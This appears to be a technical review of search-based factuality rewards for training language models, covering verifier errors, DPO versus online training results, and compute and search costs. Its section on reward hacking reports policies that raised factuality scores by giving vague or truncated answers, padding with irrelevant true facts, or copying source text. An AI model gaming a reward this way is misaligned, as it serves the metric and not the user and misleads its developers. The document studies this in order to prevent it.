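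Those figures may sound poor, but a perfect judge wouldn't necessarily do much better. Suppose each student is correct with probability $a$ and they make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with each student only about 84% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5-nano would be right about 89% of the time, more often than either student. The assumption is generous, since some claims are hard for everyone, and shared mistakes would make all three look more accurate than they are.

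People agree much more often when they have something definite to check against. The three annotators for *TALE* had reference answers, and they all gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time. However, an error in a reference answer would usually carry over into all three verdicts.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which examines how models use the evidence they retrieve, combines several kinds of grader. A program first checks whatever can be checked mechanically, such as whether a quotation appears word for word on an archived copy of the cited page. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grades much of the rest, but only on types of question where it has matched human labels at least 90% of the time. People decide the remaining cases and read every citation that seems to misrepresent its source before it counts against the model being tested. DeepSeek gave the same answer as people in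 30 of 31 cases on whether a source supports a claim. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and these graders check an answer against a known page, which is easier than finding the right page.

### How honest search goes wrong

A search can mislead a judge even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which TALE disagreed with the human verdict and sorted them into five types: misunderstood questions, incomplete evidence, faulty reasoning, reliance on the judge's own false beliefs, and conflicting sources.

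**Missed evidence.** One question asked which tournament an actor in the film *Wing Chun* had won several times. The candidate answer was that Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament. The search confirmed that Yen was in the film but found nothing about his victories, so TALE rejected the answer. A better query can sometimes find the missing evidence. When Badshah and colleagues searched with the original question instead of writing queries, Macro-F1 on AmbigQA fell from 0.957 to 0.844 for GPT-4o-mini's answers. Performance improved up to the third round of searching but declined at the fourth, probably because of redundant or irrelevant results.

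**Outdated evidence.** Another candidate answer said that Félix Hernández pitched the last perfect game in Major League Baseball, in August 2012. A web search found a later one, by Domingo Germán in June 2023, and TALE correctly rejected the answer. In OpenReward's 2018 copy of Wikipedia, Hernández's game is still the latest, so a search there would probably support the outdated answer. That would be worse than finding nothing, because the judge would have a source for the wrong verdict.

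Searching the live web avoids relying on an outdated index, but pages change or disappear, and a search engine may rank them differently from one day to the next. The same biography could therefore get different scores at different times. Saving the pages, as *Retrieved but Not Read* does, makes the check repeatable, but the saved copies become outdated over time.

A judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Asked when the Royal Liverpool Hospital opened before its redevelopment, a candidate model answered 2022. TALE's first search found that the hospital had opened in 1978, and TALE recorded this as the date the question asked for. Its next search returned the 2022 reopening, and TALE ultimately accepted the candidate's answer. Smaller verifiers seem to make more mistakes of this kind. When judging GPT-3.5's answers on HotpotQA, TALE had a kappa of 0.557 with GPT-4o-mini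 as the verifier and 0.328 with Mistral 7B, which sometimes didn't recognize that it had no supporting evidence.

TALE's prompt allows the judge to use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive. This lets the judge accept a true answer that the search failed to confirm, but it also reintroduces the errors that search was meant to correct. Badshah and colleagues found cases in which the judge invented a justification after an unclear search.

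Most of these errors can affect label-trained reward models too. If a verifier often confuses a building's reopening with its original opening, the mistake enters the labels, and more labels from the same verifier won't correct it. Occasional random mistakes do less harm in training because they tend to cancel out over many examples. A tool-using reward model, however, applies each mistake directly to the answer it is scoring.

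### When does search stop paying?

A simple model shows how these errors limit accuracy. Let $f$ be the share of claims for which the search finds useful evidence, $v$ the share of correct verdicts when it does, and $b$ the judge's accuracy when it has only its own knowledge. The overall accuracy is

$$A = fv + (1-f)b$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the search finds evidence for 80% of claims, the verifier is right on 90% of those, and the judge is right on 70% of the rest. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%. If a judge that never searches is right on 70% of all claims, search adds 16 percentage points.

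| Evidence found | Correct verdicts with evidence | Accuracy otherwise | Overall accuracy | Gain over never searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% | +16 points |
| 40% | 90% | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 91% | −4 points |

The gain equals $f(v-b)$. A search that rarely finds anything adds little. Search lowers accuracy only when the verifier reading the evidence is less reliable than the judge's own knowledge, which could easily happen with a weak verifier or well-known facts. This may also explain part of the result from Findeis and colleagues. The ArenaHard prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy without search from 63% to 78%, which left little to gain from a search system that was right about 80% of the time.

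The calculation so far uses the same accuracy without search for every claim. In practice, search probably misses the more obscure claims, which the judge also gets wrong more often. Suppose that, without search, the judge is correct on 75% of the claims with findable evidence and 50% of the others, which still averages 70%. Search then raises its overall accuracy to 82%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

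Search can make a judge slightly less accurate if the judge starts with more knowledge. KLCF's truthfulness model, which judges claims without evidence, reached 83.5% accuracy with its 14-billion-parameter base. If a judge with that accuracy were right about only half of the claims that search misses, it would have to be right about nearly 92% of the rest. Replacing it on those remaining claims with a search-based verifier that is 90% accurate would lower overall accuracy to 82%. The KLCF test used balanced sets of claims labelled from Wikipedia, so the model's accuracy on a real policy's claims could be quite different.

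A failed search can also lower accuracy if the judge rejects claims because it found no evidence for them. Suppose 70% of the claims without evidence are true and the judge rejects every claim without evidence. It is then right about only 30% of them, and its overall accuracy falls from 86% to 78%. Outdated evidence also lowers accuracy. If one in ten of the claims with evidence has become false since the index was made, and the judge always relies on the old page, $v$ falls from 90% to 81%. With the other numbers at their original values, overall accuracy falls from 86% to about 79%.

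All these figures are for single claims, and ranking two long answers is harder. Suppose two biographies make the same ten claims, all true, except that one gives the wrong birth year. A judge checks all twenty claims separately, with 86% accuracy and independent errors, then chooses the biography with more supported claims, or tosses a coin if they tie. It chooses the accurate biography only about 68% of the time, because its mistakes on the nine shared claims can outweigh the difference in birth year. With 70% accuracy per claim, the figure is about 58%, so a 16-point advantage on single claims shrinks to 10 points on pairs. A judge with 86% accuracy that checked only the two birth years would choose correctly 86% of the time.

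## What happens to a language model trained against each design?

A reward model can do well on a fixed set of answer pairs and still train a policy badly, because during training the policy's answers drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. A more direct test is to train a policy against each design and check its answers afterwards. Two groups have done something close to this, each training one copy of a language model by DPO on retrieval-based labels and another copy online against a reward that compares every new answer with web pages. In one study, online training removed far more errors than DPO. In the other, both methods produced equally accurate answers, but DPO made the answers worse in other ways.

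### The binary reward on Qwen3-8B

Chen, Asai and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They selected prompts that called for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For offline training, the starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt and VeriScore rated them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, used the top-rated answer to each prompt. DPO used the two answers with the largest gap in score, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%.

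The online runs used GRPO with one of three rewards: VeriScore, the binary reward, or a 0-to-10 score from a language model that judged overall quality without searching. The table gives averages over two long-answer tests and two short-answer tests. A claim in a long answer counts as incorrect if the retrieved passages don't support it. AlpacaEval is a general chatbot test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and the score is corrected for length.

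| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, judge without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In long answers, both search-based rewards lowered the hallucination rate by at least 21 points, compared with 8.5 points for DPO. Online training alone can't explain this, because the policy trained online against the judge became slightly less accurate. Factual accuracy had little effect on that judge's scores. In one example, correcting the error in an answer raised the answer's score by only 0.1.

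The binary reward did best, even though the final test resembled the competing VeriScore reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same instructions to extract and verify claims in that reward and in the test, though with different models.

The two search-based rewards differed most on AlpacaEval, where the policy lost 12.5 points when trained with VeriScore and 0.8 points when trained with the binary reward. The researchers had already stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, about half the usual number, to limit the damage.

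The effects were weaker on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The binary reward lowered the long-answer hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, and VeriScore lowered it to 46.9%. VeriScore reduced this model's AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points. The 4B runs used a KL penalty three times as strong as the 8B runs did, so the weaker penalty, rather than the reward itself, may explain part of the larger AlpacaEval drop on Qwen3-8B.

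### Where the errors went

Training with the binary reward reduced the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the average biography lost about 16 incorrect claims. The model seems to have learned which claims to leave out, without needing new facts.

On short questions, the policy learned to say "I don't know". One test was PopQA, and the other was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. Incorrect answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. The paper's abstract describes this as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, at 62% and 43%. (The abstract's 39.3% for long answers is a relative reduction.)

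The trained policy declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The other reported figures imply that the starting model declined about 8% and 1%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. If the remaining answers stayed the same, the starting model had correctly answered only about 5% of the PopQA questions that the policy newly declined, compared with 22% if the policy had declined at random. The policy also retained its knowledge, since its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6% when the test required an answer to every question, against 20.2% before training.

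"I don't know" always earns the full reward, but the policy didn't learn to decline every question because GRPO scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same question. Suppose the policy responds to a question eight times and is wrong five times, right twice, and declines once. The wrong answers earn 0 and have an advantage of about −0.8, while the other three responses earn 1 and have an advantage of about +1.3. Training therefore reinforces each correct answer as strongly as it reinforces declining. If all eight answers are correct, they all earn 1, so their advantages are 0 and training doesn't push the policy towards declining.

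If all eight are wrong, there is no training signal either. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes outputs "I don't know", as Qwen3-8B does. It also relies on the KL penalty, because the reward for a correct answer is no higher than the reward for a refusal.

### Meta's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B

Chen and colleagues at Meta started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason before answering. They first taught it to do so with SFT on about 3,000 of its own answers, each the most precise of ten for its prompt. They then trained one copy by DPO on 3,700 pairs and another by GRPO with the version of their search-based reward that has a relevance term but no separate term for detail.

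The table shows averages across six sets of factual prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

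DPO and online training reached almost the same precision. But GPT-4o picked the starting model's answers over the DPO model's most of the time, while online training produced answers slightly better than the starting model's.

Online training may not account for the whole 16.6-point gap in win rate, because the two runs rewarded different things. Chen and colleagues at Meta picked the DPO pairs by precision, with a limit on length, and did not consider relevance. The online reward added 0.1 whenever a judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. They also trained online with other versions of the reward, which shows how much this preference term contributed.

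| Online reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, online training had a win rate of 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO. Adding the term raised the win rate by 10.9 points, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the full gap between online training and DPO. The other third may not come entirely from online training, because the DPO answers came from the original Llama with two worked examples in its prompt, not from the SFT model that DPO then trained. A fairer comparison would use DPO pairs in which the more precise answer is also at least as relevant, but Meta's study has no such run.

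An attempt to repeat this kind of training had little success. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* ran 400 training steps with the relevance term and 400 without it, and scores on long answers differed by less than two points. Even with the term, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in only about a third of cases. But the average reward rose by just 0.014 over a run, so the policy had hardly responded to the reward. The result is better evidence that the training method is hard to get working than that the relevance term is useless.

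### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested biographies, which helps to locate the disagreement about accuracy. The DPO step itself did about equally well in each. It raised precision from 23.8% to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 36.5% to 46.6% for Llama after SFT. The stages around it differed much more:

| Gain in precision on biographies | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9 points | 10.6 points |
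| DPO | 9.3 points, from the starting model | 10.1 points, after SFT |
| Online training with search | 24.5 points (VeriScore) or 30.4 (binary), from the starting model | 10.6 points, after SFT |

SFT probably helped Llama more than Qwen3 because it introduced reasoning, which Qwen3 already had. SFT also shortened the answers, and omitting claims is an easy way to raise precision.

The difference in online training may come largely from the number of answers scored. A 2,000-step run on Qwen3-8B, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produces 256,000 scored answers. The VeriScore run was half as long, so it produced 128,000. Meta's run went once through about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, or roughly 16,000 answers. DPO may have done about as well as online training in Meta's study simply because the online run was short. The studies also used different verifiers and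 training prompts, so these comparisons are rough.

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward without a relevance term, which makes it most like Meta's precision-only run, and both runs lowered answer quality. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that online training for factual precision alone makes answers worse. Either a relevance term or the binary reward can largely prevent this.

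The DPO results are harder to reconcile, since DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by only 1.7 points but left Llama with a win rate of 37.8%. One likely reason is that DPO changed Qwen3-8B less overall. Another is that AlpacaEval contains many everyday requests where facts hardly matter, while Meta measured win rates only on factual prompts.

### Separating online training from search

Neither study shows how much the search at evaluation time contributes, because only the policies trained online had their latest answers checked against evidence. *DeepSeekMath* found an advantage for online training without any search, so some of the gain in these studies could come from online training alone.

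A third run would separate the effect of searching during training from the effect of using GRPO instead of DPO. Researchers would train a reward model on the labels used for DPO, freeze it, and run GRPO against it with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. If the resulting policy did as well as the one trained with search, the fresh evidence would be adding little. If it did no better than the DPO policy, most of the benefit would come from the fresh evidence.

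The answer could also change during the run, as the policy's responses become less like the ones that were labeled. Researchers could check a sample of its responses by search every hundred steps and compare the results with the reward model's scores. When the two diverge would show how long one set of labels stays useful.

KLCF comes closest to supplying this missing run. Li and colleagues' most informative comparison is between the truthfulness model used alone and FActScore run during training, because neither rewards coverage. The policy trained against the frozen truthfulness model had higher precision but much lower recall than the one trained with FActScore.

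So online training can make a policy more precise without any search during training. But this was a favourable test, because the truthfulness model's labels came from the same prompts the policy trained on. Li and colleagues describe their reward as anchored to verified knowledge that the base model already expresses. That anchor should become less useful as the policy moves away from the base model, but the final scores don't show whether this had begun.

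Kang and colleagues also improved policies by training them online against frozen reward models, but they had no search-based run for comparison. No experiment described here varies online training and search separately while keeping everything else the same.

### Reward hacking with search in place

Search makes it harder to earn a reward with false claims, but the policies in these studies still learned several ways to raise a factuality reward while making their answers less useful.

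Chen, Asai and colleagues tried the binary reward with different KL penalties. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. The win rate didn't fall with a coefficient of 0.003. They presumably used Qwen3-4B for this comparison, since the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 and kept its score. The right coefficient evidently depends on the model, so anyone reusing the method may need to tune it.

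Retrieval-based labels create the same incentive. The more accurate of two answers tends to be shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model trained with DPO can learn to prefer short answers in general. Both groups therefore paired only answers of similar length. Meta did not control for length in SFT, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

**True but irrelevant statements.** In an early Meta experiment, the policy was asked who Leon Wildes is. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This response scores well on precision and on the number of supported claims, but it tells the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

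The relevance term in Meta's reward is too small to cancel the advantage of such an answer. Suppose an honest biography has six supported claims out of ten, which gives a precision term of 6/11, or 0.55. If the law lecture has 38 supported claims out of 40, its precision term is 38/41, or 0.93. The lecture would still score well above the biography after losing the 0.1 for relevance.

The term probably works because a policy changes gradually. If the policy adds two true but irrelevant statements to the honest biography, the precision term rises from 6/11 to 8/13, a gain of 0.07. If the judge no longer prefers the biography because of them, the policy loses 0.1. The first steps towards the lecture therefore don't increase the reward, even though the finished lecture would. This protection is weaker if the judge overlooks a little padding, or if the reward for detail is large. With λ at 0.1,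 Meta's policy made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained policy tended to write superficial, high-level text. A vague claim such as "he made important contributions to botany" is easier to support than "he described forty species of fern", and each counts as one claim. Checking claims against saved web pages may also have encouraged this, because a true, specific detail missing from those pages lowers precision, while at least one page usually supports a general remark.

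Leaving out a detail can improve an answer rather than game the reward. When Meta's starting model described Bellevue Hospital in New York, it invented a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model wrote only that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city, which is vaguer but better. Counting supported claims can't separate this kind of restraint from empty generality, so the steady number of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies doesn't prove that they stayed equally informative. The stable AlpacaEval score gives some reassurance.

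The usual factuality measures can miss these problems. In Meta's ablation, the model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision of any version and the second-highest number of supported claims. Someone looking only at those two numbers might have picked it as the best model. But GPT-4o rated its answers lowest, because much of the gain came from general statements that had little to do with the question.

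Chen, Asai and colleagues tested which features of the binary reward protect against this. When they made VeriScore binary with a threshold of 0.5, the policy still exploited VeriScore's sensitivity to style. When the whole-answer verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the policy exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict led to true but less relevant statements. Protection seems to require both judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit.

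Other studies suggest that the binary approach is not a complete solution. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that strict rewards for staying within the evidence made long answers "safer but thinner". The reward with the best trade-off combined evidence, relevance and a checklist of what each answer should cover, without an all-or-nothing condition. One of the paper's two models was Qwen3-4B, which Chen, Asai and colleagues also used, so the different conclusions probably come from the prompts or the exact reward.

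A policy can also exploit the reward when it is given its sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studied policies that receive passages along with the question and earn a reward for sentences the passages support. A copied sentence is always supported, so the reward rises as the policy copies more sentences and writes fewer of its own. Every existing method the paper tested raised the reward, but two language models acting as judges preferred none of the resulting policies to the starting model.

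*Copying Is Not Grounding* attributes part of this to GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. The binary reward has the reverse problem. If a biography of the botanist gets only his birth year wrong, training also makes its nine correct claims less likely, and it takes many other answers to separate the wrong claim from the correct ones.

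Nearly all the evidence about quality in these studies comes from language models acting as judges. Chen and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, citing cost. Judge models have preferences, and a policy trained against one judge may learn to produce answers that fit preferences other judges share.

### A rerun that found little gain

*Only Say What You Know*, from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, proposes calibration-aware generation and reruns both search-based rewards as baselines. Its results for these rewards are much weaker than those originally reported. The table gives VeriScore precision and recall, averaged over five sets of prompts. The starting Llama model had already received some reasoning training.

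| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Online, VeriScore with detail and relevance | 60.3% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Online, binary reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 62.6% | 81.0% |
| Calibration-aware SFT | 70.8% | 73.1% | 70.4% | 79.0% |

Neither search-based reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points. The paper's main table doesn't show this for Llama because it combines precision and recall into one score. That score rose by more than six points with either reward, but the gain came from more supported claims, not a lower share of unsupported ones.

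The results differ most on biographies. *Only Say What You Know* found that the binary reward lowered Qwen3-8B's precision on them from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise of 30 points for the same model. Different verifiers and passages could hardly explain a gap that large, so the training itself must have differed. The paper gives few details of its reruns beyond the reward formulas.

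Llama's results also look odd. The binary reward has no term for detail and tends to favour short answers, yet it raised recall by 13 points, almost exactly as much as the reward that has such a term. Something else in the training probably had more influence than either reward, since two such different rewards produced nearly the same policy. Researchers also tend to tune baselines less carefully than their own method, which may have weakened the reruns. Still, together with the failed attempt in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the reruns give reason to doubt that the original gains are easy to reproduce.

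Calibration-aware generation uses retrieval-based labels and no search during training. The starting model writes its reasoning and an answer, and VeriScore checks every step of the reasoning. A step gets the tag "reliable" if the search results support enough of its claims (a threshold of 40% to 50% worked best) and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then edits the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. SFT trains the model to write the reasoning, the tags and the edited answer. If its reasoning about the botanist includes an uncertain birth year, the model should learn to tag that step as unreliable and leave the year out of its answer.

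This raised precision by 10.6 points for Qwen3-8B but lowered its recall by 6.4 points. For Llama, precision rose by 7.5 points and recall also rose. The answers seem to depend on the tags. When the researchers randomly changed "unreliable" tags to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

Here an offline method with labels made in advance beat both online methods with search. It may do better than DPO on similar labels because it learns whether each step of the reasoning is right, while DPO learns only which of two whole answers is better. GPT-5's editing may also have given it an advantage, though a check found that 96% of the edited answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer. The training labels and the final test both rely on VeriScore, which could favour the method somewhat. Both groups behind the search-based rewards have released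 their code, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with the original settings.

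## How much time and computing does checking at evaluation time cost?

The binary-reward run on Qwen3-8B scored roughly 256,000 answers, and a search-based reward has to check each one before the policy can learn from it. A two-minute delay per answer hardly matters when testing a finished model, but it can make training impractical. Good engineering removes most of the waiting, but developers still have to pay search fees and use time on GPUs, the processors that run language models.

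### Where the seconds go

*VeriFastScore* counts the calls that VeriScore makes for an average answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims.

| Stage | Calls | What each call has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 14, one per sentence | The finished answer |
| Searching | 23, one per claim | The extraction of that claim |
| Giving verdicts | 23, one per claim | The search results for that claim |

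These 60 calls take about 100 seconds when made one after another, with 21 seconds spent on searches and 83 on model calls. That is about 0.9 seconds per search and 2.2 seconds per model call. The three stages must run in order, but the calls within a stage don't depend on one another. If the calls within each stage ran at once, the answer would take only as long as one extraction, one search and one verdict, or about 5.4 seconds.

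Chen and colleagues at Meta cut the average time to check an answer from 2 minutes with the original VeriScore to under 5 seconds. They batched the extraction requests for all sentences, ran the searches concurrently, and batched the verdicts. Eight copies of the verifier, Llama-3.3-70B, ran on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training used another 32 and generating answers used 8, so the verifier took up 44% of the GPUs.

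Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Li and colleagues timed three rewards on 50 answers, running each on two H100s with models of the same size.

| Reward | One call at a time | In parallel | Searches per answer | Tokens read per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 57,000 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 334,000 |
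| KLCF | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,500 |

Running VeriScore in parallel made it more than 20 times as fast, but it still read almost the same number of tokens. KLCF never searches, but it still takes time because it checks each claim separately. A label-trained reward model that reads the whole answer once would be faster.

Reward models that choose each search after reading the previous result gain less from parallel calls. At the speeds above, three rounds of writing a query and searching, followed by a verdict, would take about 11.5 seconds. This is twice as long as VeriScore with all its calls in parallel, even though VeriScore runs 23 searches instead of 3.

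### The sum for a whole run

Meta's online run had 16,000 answers to check. The table shows how long checking them one at a time would take, and how long two larger workloads from earlier sections would take at the same speeds.

| Workload | Scored answers | At 2 minutes each | At 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's online run | 16,000 | 533 hours | 22 hours |
| Binary-reward run on Qwen3-8B | 256,000 | 356 days | 15 days |
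| One pass through DeepSeekMath's questions | 9.2 million | 35 years | 1.5 years |

Checking with the original VeriScore would have taken 22 days even for Meta's small run. Larger runs have to check many answers at the same time, which requires more copies of the verifier.

### Why a slow reward leaves hardware idle

In the simplest form of online training, writing, scoring and updating happen one after another, so the policy neither writes nor learns while its answers are being scored. When Li and colleagues trained with FActScore, writing the answers took 35 seconds per cycle, and scoring them took 93% of the cycle's time.

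Asynchronous training lets these stages overlap. In a mild form, the reward model scores each answer as soon as it is finished, while the policy writes others. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes doing this because judging code took long enough to leave GPUs idle. *RollPacker* (2025) measured speedups of 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times on three language models.

In a stronger form, the policy moves on to later batches before the scores for earlier ones arrive, so some of the answers it learns from come from an older version of itself. ROLL Flash, the training system in *Part II* (2025), limits how many versions old an answer may be. This matters because much of the advantage of online training seems to come from scoring what the current policy writes.

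Overlapping stages can't make a cycle shorter than its slowest stage. With FActScore, scoring takes 1,056 seconds, so perfect overlap would have shortened Li and colleagues' cycle from 1,141 seconds to 1,056, or by 7%. With KLCF's reward, which takes 127 seconds, perfect overlap would have shortened the cycle from 212 seconds to 127, or by 40%. So a developer with a slow search-based reward should make the checking faster before working on overlap.

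In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which used a reward without search, scoring answers with a language model made each training step 79.9% longer than scoring them with simple rules. Overlapping scoring with answer generation cut this overhead to 43.5%, and then switching to a faster evaluator cut it to 7.7%.

Asynchronous scoring can even slow training. *StageBreaker* (2026) found a slowdown of 20% to 29% when training models that generate video. The system had moved scoring onto separate GPUs, which were busy for only 36% of each step, while the GPUs left for training were overloaded. *LlamaRL* (2025) offers a mathematical argument that asynchronous training can always be faster than synchronous training on the same hardware, but it assumes that developers divide the GPUs well between the stages, so the two results are compatible. Meta's 32 verifier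 GPUs could be similarly underused if scoring finishes early, though waiting for a search engine doesn't require a GPU.

### One verdict per answer, and pages saved in advance

Doing less work per answer also saves time. *VeriFastScore* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, using each sentence of the answer as a search query. On average, searching took 13.5 seconds and the model took 9.5, for a total of 23 seconds, compared with about 104 for VeriScore. These averages imply a speedup of 4.5 times. The paper reports 6.6, perhaps because it averaged the speedups for individual answers. The faster model gave a different verdict on 17.6% of VeriScore's claims and missed another 15%.

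The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives one verdict on the whole answer. Its verifier reads up to eight chunks of 512 tokens once, or about 4,100 tokens in total. Their VeriScore reward reads up to four chunks of 256 tokens for every claim, or about 23,600 tokens for an answer with 23 claims. With four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s, the binary verifier handled 2 to 4 times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time, depending on answer length. Both rewards used saved pages in these experiments, so the speedup probably comes from the single verdict and not from avoiding live searches.

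Saving the pages also reduces the number of searches. One search per prompt supplied up to ten pages, so the run on Qwen3-8B, which drew about 32,000 prompts, needed at most about 32,000 searches. Searching separately for 23 claims in each of 256,000 answers would have taken about 5.9 million.

The saved pages may contain nothing about a detail that the policy invents, because the search query was a reference answer rather than the policy's answer. They also miss anything that happened after the search. A mistake in the reference answer could lead the search to pages that repeat it.

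*VeriFastScore* tested how the choice of query affects search results by searching for evidence on the same answers twice, once with whole sentences and once with the claims taken from them. Only 17% of the pages found with claims were also found with sentences, and for about 40% of claims, none were. A different answer to the same prompt would probably lead to even less overlap. But different pages can contain the same facts, and the faster model's scores still correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 when it was given the pages found with sentences, compared with 0.87 when it was given those found with claims.

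A larger local collection reduces the risk. *REDSearcher* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, replaced live search during training with a local collection of tens of millions of documents. The collection includes every page its developers retrieved while writing the training questions, so it contains what a model needs to answer them. A local collection used for a factuality reward can't be guaranteed to contain the evidence it needs, because nobody knows in advance what the policy will claim.

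### What the searches cost

Meta and *VeriFastScore* bought their searches from Serper, which sells Google results. Serper charges $1 per 1,000 searches in its smallest package and $0.30 in its largest, which contains 12.5 million searches, according to Toolradar's *Serper Pricing 2026* (2026). DataForSEO's *SERP API* page advertises a similar service from $0.60 per 1,000 pages of results. Services designed for AI systems, which return more of the text itself, cost $5 to $7.50 per 1,000, according to a September 2026 comparison in Keenable's *Serper sells Google SERPs at $1 per 1,000* (2026).

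At these prices, searching is affordable for a small run. The answers in Meta's tests contained about 40 claims after training. If the training answers were similar, 16,000 of them would need 640,000 searches, at one search per claim. Those searches would cost $640 at Serper's highest price, or $3,200 to $4,800 with the services for AI systems. Paying people to check the same answers would cost $64,000, at the $4 per answer that Chen and colleagues at Meta cite.

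The verifier probably costs more than cheap searches. Twenty-two hours on 32 GPUs is about 710 GPU-hours, or $1,420 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Overlapping the checks would lower this cost. Search fees would matter much more in a run with 9.2 million scored answers, where 368 million searches would cost about $110,000 even at $0.30 per 1,000.

Search services also limit how fast customers can search. Toolradar lists limits of 100 to 300 searches per second for Serper's larger packages, and the smallest package allows 50. Li and colleagues scored 512 answers per training step. At 52 searches per answer, FActScore would need about 26,600 searches per step, which would take at least 532 seconds at 50 per second or 89 seconds at 300. Searlo, a competing seller, reports in *SERP API pricing, 2026* (2026) that Google caps its own search interface at 10,000 searches a day, has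 closed it to new customers and will shut it down on 1 January 2027.

The delay of a single search matters less, because when all the claims are searched at once, a faster service saves a fraction of a second per answer. Keenable's *Web-search APIs split into two markets* lists delays of about 0.5 seconds for Serper and 0.67 seconds for Brave, another search service.

Training can also teach a verifier to make fewer tool calls. *OpenFC* (2026) adds a bonus of up to 0.15 to a fact-checking model's reward. One part of the bonus is halved for every two tool calls beyond a reference number taken from correct attempts. Attempts with three or fewer calls get no bonus, so the model can't get it by skipping the search.

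### When do labels made in advance cost less?

A label-trained reward model reverses this pattern of costs. Its developers pay for searching and training at the start, and each answer is cheap to score afterwards. Let $P$ be the cost of preparation, $c_s$ the cost of scoring one answer with search and $c_l$ the cost without it. The two designs cost the same when the number of scored answers reaches

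$$N = \frac{P}{c_s - c_l}$$

KLCF is the only system here with measurements of all three. Preparation took 20 hours on four H100s, and training used 16 H100s. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues checked about 693,000 claims in advance. The times per answer in the table are their scoring times divided by the 512 answers in each step.

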